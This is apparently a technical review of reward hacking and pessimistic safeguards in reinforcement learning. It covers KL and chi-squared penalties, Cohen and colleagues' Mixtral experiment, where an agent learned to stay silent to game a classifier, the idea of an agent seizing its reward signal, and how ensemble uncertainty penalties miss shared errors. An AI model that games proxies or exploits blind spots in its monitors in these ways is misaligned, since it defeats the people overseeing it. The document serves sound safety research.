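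One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy optimized for average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The definition allows this because it doesn't limit how far the two rewards may differ in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

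Let J and Ĵ be a policy's average true and proxy reward per step, discounted over time. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy π₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/c) · ( [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)] / σ̂ − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) )

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares the occupancy measures of the two policies:

χ² = average over the pairs that π visits of [ d^π(s, a) / d^π₀(s, a) − 1 ]

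This uses the same kind of ratio as the coverage measure C_π, but takes the average instead of the maximum. If the new policy visits any pair that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, the proxy equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder. Under the base policy, this remainder has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so any proxy gain beyond √((1 − c²)χ²) must come from the true reward.

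If the correlation c is 0.8, √(1 − c²) is 0.6. If a policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations and χ² is 4, the true reward rises by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If the same gain requires a χ² of 100, the lower bound is −5.6 standard deviations, so the policy could be far worse than the base policy.

The bound suggests maximizing Ĵ(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − c²). A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. However, an engineer can't calculate c without some measurements of the true reward. There may also be no policy that raises the bound above zero.

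### Why chi-squared, and why occupancy

KL divergence charges little for making a very rare action merely uncommon. Suppose there is one state, and a policy raises an action's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01, reducing all the others in proportion. The two divergences are

KL = 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

χ² = 0.01² / 0.000001 + 0.99² / 0.999999 − 1 ≈ 100

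A *nat* is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.

Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except on this action, which it overrates by 50. The action's true reward is average, and the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The base policy takes the action so rarely that the correlation between proxy and true reward is still about 0.999. The new policy takes it 1 percent of the time, which raises its average proxy reward by 0.5 but leaves its average true reward unchanged. The theorem's λ is 0.05, so the penalty is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, which cancels the false gain. A KL penalty with the same weight would subtract only 0.004. A larger KL weight would also prevent the exploitation, but it would penalize harmless changes to common actions more heavily.

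Comparing occupancy measures also detects drift into unfamiliar states that limits on actions can miss. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. At each step, the policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward.

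Computing an occupancy measure directly is impractical in large environments. Their method, ORPO, instead trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, which ORPO uses to calculate a penalty at each step. ORPO therefore needs experience from running both policies in the environment, and its penalty is only as good as the network's estimate.

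### Results in four environments

Besides traffic and diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues tested a pandemic simulator and a language model. In the diabetes task, the proxy reward prioritized the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In the pandemic task, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

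The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands. The occupancy penalties in the table compare states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
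| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the diabetes task, while the switch from KL to chi-squared usually had little effect. For the language model, the gap between the two divergences was 0.13, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Action and occupancy penalties are equivalent for the language model because a complete answer counts as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as language models take on long conversations and use tools.

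Chi-squared was not the best method in every task. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions, scored best at −10.24, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The same penalty was unreliable in traffic, where its median was −1.34 but the standard deviation across runs was 22.6.

These scores also depend on choosing the best coefficient, which engineers usually couldn't do because it requires knowing the true reward. However, chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients than the alternatives.

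### A reference policy that only imitates

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem starts from a known base policy. Often, though, the policy people trust is a person's behavior, and the reference policy is a model trained to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty can then fail even when the imitation is very good.

Suppose a person never throws cups, but an imitator gives throwing a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does. An agent that always throws has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 7 nats, from the imitator. If the proxy rewards throwing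 enough, the agent will do this despite the penalty for diverging from the imitator.

An imitator can't set such probabilities to zero, because in an unfamiliar situation it doesn't know what the person would do. A careful imitator has to leave some probability for many actions that the person would refuse. An agent that searches for reward can then pick out those actions that increase its reward.

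### Why one new event can be enough

In their main theorem, Cohen and colleagues make this argument for an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. This method gives every computer program that could predict the data a prior weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Take any event E that has never happened, and any target v below the best expected reward the agent could achieve. The theorem states that once E occurs, some policy exceeds v while its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is at most about

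Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes it. U is the reward function to be maximized, ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

The proof pairs each program that imitates the person with a slightly longer one. The longer program makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the "person" will start maximizing reward. As with the twin model in Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent, no data from before E can distinguish the two programs, so the longer one keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. The imitator therefore assigns at least about that share of its probability to reward-seeking behavior after E. The total penalty for an agent that behaves this way is at most about Δ bits. If Δ is 100,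 this bound is about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

More training data barely helps. The bound has no term for the amount of data, although E has to be more complicated as data accumulate, because more of the simple events have already occurred. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

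This result has several limitations. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it considers every possible program. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a small divergence exists, but no particular training method is guaranteed to find it. The bound is also tight only if the reward function is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that observes its rewards as numbers and adds them up, which takes a very short program. Finally, the theorem is about reward, so it becomes a safety problem if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues consider this fairly plausible for a very capable agent.

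They don't conclude that another distance would be better than KL divergence. If the constraint used total variation distance, only reward-maximizing actions would gain probability, even if the reference policy copied the trusted person perfectly. A KL constraint at least prevents the agent from taking any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

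Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate classifier's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

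They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, it could ignore the penalty, but raising the penalty enough to stop this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, though they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

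With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence from the original model occurred in the first few turns, because once a conversation consists of empty lines, the original model also predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all of them on the same strategy but followed it less consistently.

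GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared the teachers' behavior. It rated the original Mixtral's behavior better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7 percent.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to let an agent always do something that the reference policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of the people who wrote the data than from that of the model that imitates them.

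In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. An engineer who monitors only the per-token average could therefore miss a permanent change in behavior.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior with only a small penalty, but it doesn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. Silence was simple and earned high reward here, but its simplicity had nothing to do with the reward.

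### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator, based on a design from 2022. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Here is an example with three models:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cup slowly | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
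| Lower the cup quickly | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.198 | 0.050 |
| Throw the cup | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.85. The imitator uses the remaining 0.15 to ask the person what to do.

If the set contains the correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. If model 2 is correct, any chance of throwing the cup makes both divergences infinite. The designers can make it as likely as they wish that the set always contains the correct model by admitting less plausible models, provided the correct model has some prior weight. But the models in a larger set disagree more, which leads to more requests for help.

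An earlier result shows that the probability of asking tends to zero over time, but until then a person has to be available. An agent that stays this close to human behavior may also exceed human ability by less than it otherwise could. Nobody has tested the proposal, because the imitator requires too much computation and has no practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

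### Building the pessimism into the reward

Engineers can also make the reward model itself pessimistic, for example by training several reward models on the same human comparisons and using the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of their disagreement. This resembles penalizing disagreement among world models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the models can share the same errors. If people preferred the longer answer in most comparisons, every reward model may learn to favor length. Padding an answer then raises even the lowest score, and there is no disagreement to penalize.

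Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower the scores without relying on disagreement. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model. It repeatedly samples answers from a language model, keeps the one with the highest score, and adjusts the reward model to minimize

(average score of the selected answers − average score of reference answers) + w · (error in predicting the human comparisons)

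The first part lowers the scores of the answers the reward model currently favors. The second part, with weight w, stops the first from lowering scores that the human comparisons support. Like RAMBO's adversarial world model, PET looks for the worst case that still fits the data. Its theoretical guarantee also resembles those of other pessimistic methods. If PET can represent the true reward, selecting answers by the pessimistic score does nearly as well as selecting them by any other score whose choices the data cover.

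Xu and colleagues tested this on summarizing text, using language models with about a billion parameters. They trained policies with PPO, with and without a KL penalty, and had a larger language model compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often the larger model chose the policy's summary, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
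|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained with the pessimistic model, even though that policy moved very far from the reference. A large divergence is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking, and a KL penalty can exclude good policies. But the best pessimistic policy beat the ordinary method with a penalty by only 0.6 points. The advantage was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known. There the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the ordinary method 91.8.

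Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that stronger conservatism increased reward hacking. They trained a language model on preference data from AI feedback, using three strengths of KL constraint. In a second stage, they optimized each version against the average score of three reward models. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the constraint tightened. Three settings within one model family can't establish a trend, and because the same parameter set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. They attribute the increase to the stronger constraint making the model's answers less varied, but the entropy they measured before the second stage was nearly the same at all three settings.

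## How well uncertainty estimates track real error

The guarantee behind an uncertainty penalty assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the model's error wherever the planner might go. Engineers can't check this from logs, which don't cover every state and action the planner might reach, so researchers test it on benchmarks, where a simulator gives the true next state for any state and action. They have found that good penalties usually rank errors in roughly the right order but are often much smaller than the errors themselves.

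### Ranking, calibration and a bound

Suppose a world model predicts where a cup will end up after each of four actions. The table gives the true error of each prediction in millimeters, along with three possible estimates of that error.

| | Slow grip | Quick grip | Regrip | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Estimate A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Estimate B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
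| Estimate C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Estimate A ranks the actions correctly by error but is too small for every action. The usual measure of ordering is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, about 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation ignores the size of the estimates, so A scores 1.

Estimate B is right on average, since the true errors have a mean of 4. An estimate is *calibrated* if errors fall within its stated range as often as they should, which for normally distributed errors means about 68 percent of them within one standard deviation. But an estimate can be right on average and still be too low for the action the planner chooses. B covers the three smaller errors but understates the error for the throw, and if the model overestimates how well throwing works, the planner will throw.

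Only C covers every error, as the guarantee requires, but its penalty is the same for all four actions, so it doesn't help the arm choose among them.

A larger penalty weight λ can turn an uncertainty estimate that ranks errors well into an upper bound on those errors. Multiplying A by 25 makes it at least as large as each of the four errors. But to choose 25, an engineer would need to know the error for the throw, which isn't in the logs.

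### Testing penalties on policies that exploit the model

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the first systematic comparison of the penalties in use. They computed six penalties from ensembles of the same kind. The first four were MOPO's largest predicted spread, MOReL's largest difference between means, the ensemble standard deviation, and its square, the ensemble variance. The fifth, *log-likelihood variance*, measures how much the networks differ in the log-probability they give to a next state drawn from one of them. The sixth, *leave-one-out KL*, is the KL divergence between one network's prediction and the combined prediction of the others.

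The researchers ran two tests. In the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the errors on datasets that other policies had produced with the same simulated robot. In the exploitation test, they first trained policies inside the model with no penalty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They ran these policies in the model, then loaded each simulated state and action into the benchmark's simulator to find the true next state. The second test is closer to what happens when an agent plans with a learned model.

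The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error of the predicted next state, averaged over datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
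| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation tracked real error best, or tied for best, throughout. On HalfCheetah, its rank correlation with error fell from 0.82 on other policies' data to 0.61 on rollouts from the exploiting policies, while on Hopper it stayed at 0.79. Lu and colleagues conclude from the HalfCheetah result that penalties still need work to detect the errors that arise in offline training. The Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the errors and not just their order, was lower, between 0.52 and 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation.

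Model error came in spikes rather than simply growing along a rollout, and the model could return to accurate predictions after a spike. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the penalties detect the steps with the largest errors. They measured the probability that a penalty is higher on a randomly chosen bad step than on a randomly chosen ordinary one. For the ensemble standard deviation, this was 0.90 when the bad steps were the worst 10 percent and 0.93 when they were the worst 1 percent. But because the worst 1 percent of steps are so rare, many of the steps flagged as belonging to that group did not. The share that did averaged only about 0.25 across thresholds.

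They repeated the test with a different target, the distance from each simulated state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. The probabilities fell to 0.79 for the most distant 10 percent and 0.90 for the most distant 1 percent. The better penalties therefore track error in the dynamics more closely than distance from the data. Such a penalty lets a robot arm move well outside its logs as long as the networks agree there, while a behavior constraint would discourage it from doing so. This freedom helps if the networks are right but is dangerous if they all make the same mistake.

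Uncertainty estimates that tracked real error more closely seemed to improve scores. Lu and colleagues averaged 49.0 on D4RL's walking and running tasks using the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted penalty weight, with the same settings on every dataset. They reported that this was 43 percent higher than MOPO's average, even though MOPO's settings had been tuned for each environment. When they searched for the best settings on each dataset, they averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO. The best settings they found used the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine of the twelve datasets and MOPO's penalty on the other three, so factors other than rank correlation also mattered.

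These tests used environments without randomness. In more recent tests, Ni and colleagues found rank correlations below 0.6 in five of 18 combinations of training and evaluation data. They argue that this matters less for their own method, which does not rely on explicit pessimism.

### How search finds the penalties that are too small

A search can easily find an option whose penalty is too small, as the hundred equally good grips from the first section show. Their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner subtracts a penalty of 2 from each estimate, any one grip has only a 2.3 percent chance of being overestimated by more than the penalty. But because the penalties are equal, the planner still picks the grip with the highest estimate, and that grip's overestimate exceeds 2 in 90 percent of cases.

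The margin in the bandit example avoided this problem by dividing the allowed chance of error between the two grips. Here, a penalty of about 3.3 would reduce the chance of any failure to 5 percent. But a planner that searches over continuous motor commands for many steps has no obvious number of options to divide by.

If the penalty varies, training also favors steps where it is too low. The exploitation test doesn't measure this effect, because Lu and colleagues trained those policies without a penalty. A policy trained on the penalized reward could reach steps where the penalty tracks the error less closely than they reported.

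### How often the penalty covers the error

Akgül and colleagues measured how often the penalty was at least as large as the error in the value target, using ten episodes on each of twelve D4RL datasets. MOPO's penalty was large enough on about 6 percent of steps on average, ranging from 1 to 14 percent across datasets. The average was 33 percent of steps for MOBILE and 41 percent for their own method. On every dataset, all three penalties were smaller than the error on average.

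None of these methods comes close to meeting the requirements of the theorem for pessimistic value iteration, yet two of them average nearly 80 on the benchmark. Their scores are evidence that the penalties are useful, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The experiments with perfect models suggested another explanation, that penalties keep agents away from states with untrained values.

Giving the penalty a larger weight may not be enough, because the factor by which it is too small can grow along a rollout. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this in a published world model for a four-legged robot, which uses the disagreement of five predictors as a reward penalty. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, and disagreement ranked errors better than a count of the steps did. But where 68 percent of errors should have been within one standard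 deviation, only 16 percent were at the first step, and 4.6 percent over 100 steps.

To bring those figures up to 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps. A weight that is right for the first step is therefore nearly five times too small over 100 steps. Part of the cause was that the published code averaged the five predictions at each step and fed the average back to all five predictors, so they never drifted apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. The study covers one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policies, so the effect on performance is unknown.

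### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement can measure only part of an ensemble's error. If μᵢ is the prediction of network i, μ̄ is the average prediction and y is the true outcome, then

average of (μᵢ − y)² = average of (μᵢ − μ̄)² + (μ̄ − y)²

The first term on the right is the spread of the predictions, which the agent can calculate. The second is the error the networks share, which the agent cannot calculate without knowing y. Suppose five networks predict that a cup will slide 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 centimeters, and it slides 9 centimeters. The spread contributes 0.02 to the average squared error, and the shared error contributes 16. Training more networks in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the spread, but the agent still couldn't calculate the shared error.

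Networks that learn from the same logs have many reasons to share errors. In the model Singh tested, the predictors also shared 89 percent of their parameters. Using five separately trained networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps, although they also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. These networks still disagreed too little relative to their error.

Training can even remove the spread. The code Singh examined drew a sample from each predicted normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalized the sample's squared distance from the true outcome y. On average this equals (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, however random the outcome is. That method discarded σ, but the same mistake would ruin a penalty like MOPO's, which depends on σ. Chenreddy and Delage warn that their own method, which trains a distribution of Q-values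 towards a common target, can similarly shrink the distribution to a single point without some extra constraint.

World models that learn from images can hide shared errors in another way. They usually compress each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predict the next latent state. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the design used in Dreamer, a well-known family of such models. When a model of joint angles and velocities starts from an unfamiliar state, its rollout tends to become unstable, and disagreement rises with the error. In the Dreamer-type models, rollouts drifted back towards familiar latent states even when the real system would have gone elsewhere, and disagreement then fell while the true error stayed high.

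A model's rollout can drift back to familiar states when the real system would not. An arm might knock over a cup, for example, while the rollout returns to an upright one. The networks make similar predictions for an upright cup, so the penalty disappears. Berger and colleagues also found that predicted returns could be too high when the familiar states had high rewards. Their evidence for the drift comes largely from plots of rollouts on a few simulated tasks, and they describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

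*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with future error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which was statistically inconclusive. Disagreement was therefore informative near the data but much less so farther away, where an offline agent most needs it. Combining disagreement with a separate score for how well the data supported each prediction improved the overall ranking.

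### When the world has changed

Suppose a gripper's pads have worn smooth since the logs were recorded. Every network was trained on data from before the wear, so they all predict that the gripper will hold the cup.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this kind of failure in a simulator where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors on features from a fixed image-recognition network. They also trained a separate network to read the block's position from those features, so that they could measure errors as physical distances. Then they changed the environment partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change.

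When the floor became slippery, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of ordinary runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. A lighting change that had no effect on the physics raised disagreement by 13 percent, more than any physical change did.

The predictors received three recent frames, which could show that the block was sliding. To test whether they used this information, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, which removed all signs of motion. The one-step error changed by less than 3 percent, even on the slippery floor. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the latest frame and the action were almost enough to predict the next frame, and the earlier frames added little.

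Khan and Šiljak doubt that a larger or more varied ensemble would help, because none of its members would use the evidence that the floor had changed. They suggest using predictors that infer friction and similar properties from recent motion. Their ensemble had only three members, each trained for far fewer steps than the original model, but the original also ignored the block's motion.

Even when the environment did not change, disagreement became less informative over longer rollouts. Khan and Šiljak compared errors at the same step of different rollouts and found that the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. The correlation was higher when they pooled all the steps, but only because disagreement and error both grow with time, and the step number alone predicted error equally well. Singh's study also pooled the steps,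 but there disagreement predicted error better than the step number did, so pooling alone does not explain the difference between the two results.

A planner is even less able to detect the slippery floor, because it simulates candidate plans from what it has already observed. If the floor changes after those observations, the simulation doesn't reflect the change, and the disagreement is the same as it would have been on the old floor.

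### Larger ensembles and less noisy penalties

Lu and colleagues found that the best number of networks in an ensemble depended on the environment, the data and the penalty. In some cases, adding networks improved how well the penalty ranked errors but weakened its correlation with their size. Penalties that take a maximum over the networks, such as MOPO's and MOReL's, also tend to grow as networks are added, so a weight tuned for five networks may be too large for ten. The ensemble standard deviation changed least with ensemble size.

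Large ensembles also require a lot of computation. Chenreddy and Delage replace the ensemble with a single network that takes a random input and returns a different set of plausible Q-values for each draw. But no uncertainty estimate can supply missing data. They give the example of a manager who always replaces a machine early to avoid breakdowns, so even many years of records contain no data on how an old machine would perform.

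A penalty can also be noisy because the agent calculates it from samples. MOBILE uses ten samples of the next state to estimate the spread of the value target. With ten samples from a normal distribution, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24 percent. Akgül and colleagues argue that this noise slows learning and requires larger safety margins.

Their method replaces the samples with the layer-by-layer calculation described earlier. Each layer of the Q-network consists of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. If the weighted sum is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unit's output has

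mean = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

variance = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(μ/σ) + μσ·φ(μ/σ) − mean²

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The calculation ignores correlations between units and takes about as much computation as two samples.

The resulting penalty covered the error more often than both MOPO's and MOBILE's on nine of the twelve datasets. Akgül and colleagues also tested mixed datasets with only 1 percent of the data from a good policy and the rest from a random one. With the same fixed penalty weight for all three methods, theirs averaged 37.0, compared with 32.4 for MOBILE and 27.9 for MOPO. But the calculation removes only sampling noise, so if the world model assigns too little uncertainty to its prediction that the cup will stay in the gripper, that error carries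 over unchanged into the penalty.

### Setting a threshold from held-out errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from errors on held-out data, which the model did not train on. Suppose an engineer holds out 99 recorded steps, measures the model's error on each, and uses the 95th smallest error as the threshold. If a new step comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5 percent. In general, with n held-out errors and an allowed failure rate of δ, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

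This argument works for any model and any distribution of errors, but it requires the old and new steps to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Steps from a new policy generally are not exchangeable with steps from the old one, because the new policy visits different states.

The coverage ratio C_π limits how much the guarantee can weaken. If the pairs whose errors exceed the threshold make up 5 percent of the data distribution, the new policy can spend up to C_π times that share of its time on them. With a ratio of 4, the failure rate could be 20 percent, and with a ratio of 20 or more, there is no guarantee. For the policy that favored the back corner of the bin, the ratio was 200. A weighted version of conformal prediction corrects for this shift, but it requires the ratio between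 the two distributions, which an engineer usually can't compute from the logs.

Even when the data hasn't shifted, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If throws make up 5 percent of the data, the model could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the 5 percent limit.

*UNIQ* applies conformal prediction to implicit Q-learning, which uses the same expectile level τ in every state. UNIQ adjusts τ to the uncertainty in each state:

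1. Set aside 20 percent of the records and compute the error |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| on each. Let q be a high quantile of these errors.
2. Divide the disagreement among the value networks in state s by q to get u(s).
3. Set τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + exp(b·(u(s) − 1))), where b controls how sharply τ responds.

The value estimate is therefore more cautious where the networks disagree. The method recalculates q during training.

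On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for EDAC, which needs about ten times as much memory. On four of the datasets, removing the division by q lowered UNIQ's average from 59.4 to 45.2. Most of the drop came from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. These four-dataset results are weak evidence because they come from a single training run, and the full method's 59.3 is far below the 101.6 listed for the same dataset in the main comparison.

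The conformal step also did not remove the need to tune κ, the multiple of the disagreement that UNIQ subtracts from its value targets. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the score was 58.1 at κ = 0 but 13.7 at κ = 1. The final method uses different κ values for different datasets.

*UNIQ* acknowledges that q only rescales the disagreement and gives no guarantee for any particular state. The conformal guarantee applies to the errors in item 1, but the agent acts on the disagreement in item 2. If all the value networks make the same error, their disagreement is small, and dividing it by q cannot reveal the error.

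### Detecting unfamiliar situations on robots

Seo and colleagues built a safety filter that blocks actions when its world model's uncertainty exceeds a conformal threshold. Because the steps in a run depend on each other, the method calibrates the threshold on whole runs instead of individual steps. For each held-out run, it finds the uncertainty level that only a small share of steps exceed. It then sets the threshold so that this level is above it in only a small share of runs.

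This limits false alarms on familiar runs but not missed dangers, because the held-out data contain no unfamiliar runs to show how often the filter would miss them.

Seo and colleagues measured detection on a simulated car for which they could calculate exactly which states were safe. The training data contained no states from the dangerous region. The table shows how often filters with different uncertainty measures classified states correctly, with all thresholds calibrated on the same data.

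| Uncertainty measure | Safe states identified | Unsafe states identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, with predicted randomness removed | 93% | 95% |
| Variance of the networks' predictions | 88% | 97% |
| Largest predicted spread, as in MOPO | 78% | 88% |
| Data density of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Data density of the state alone | 99% | 56% |

The first measure, which Seo and colleagues chose for their filter, had the best average of the two rates. The density of the predicted state, used alone, missed nearly half of the unsafe states. As in the rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied, the world model tended to predict familiar states even after unfamiliar actions, so the filter had to take the action into account too.

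Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states identified from 95 to 43 percent, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states identified from 93 to 85 percent.

In the block-pulling task described earlier, the filter using the variance of the networks' predictions had slightly fewer failures than the chosen filter (18 percent compared with 20 percent). But 28 percent of its runs ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 8 percent for the chosen filter.

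Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They trained the world model on 720 runs, of which 480 succeeded, 90 failed and 150 were random movements that didn't touch the tower. When they replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen, it fell less often with their filter than with one that considered only known kinds of failure. They caution that the statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

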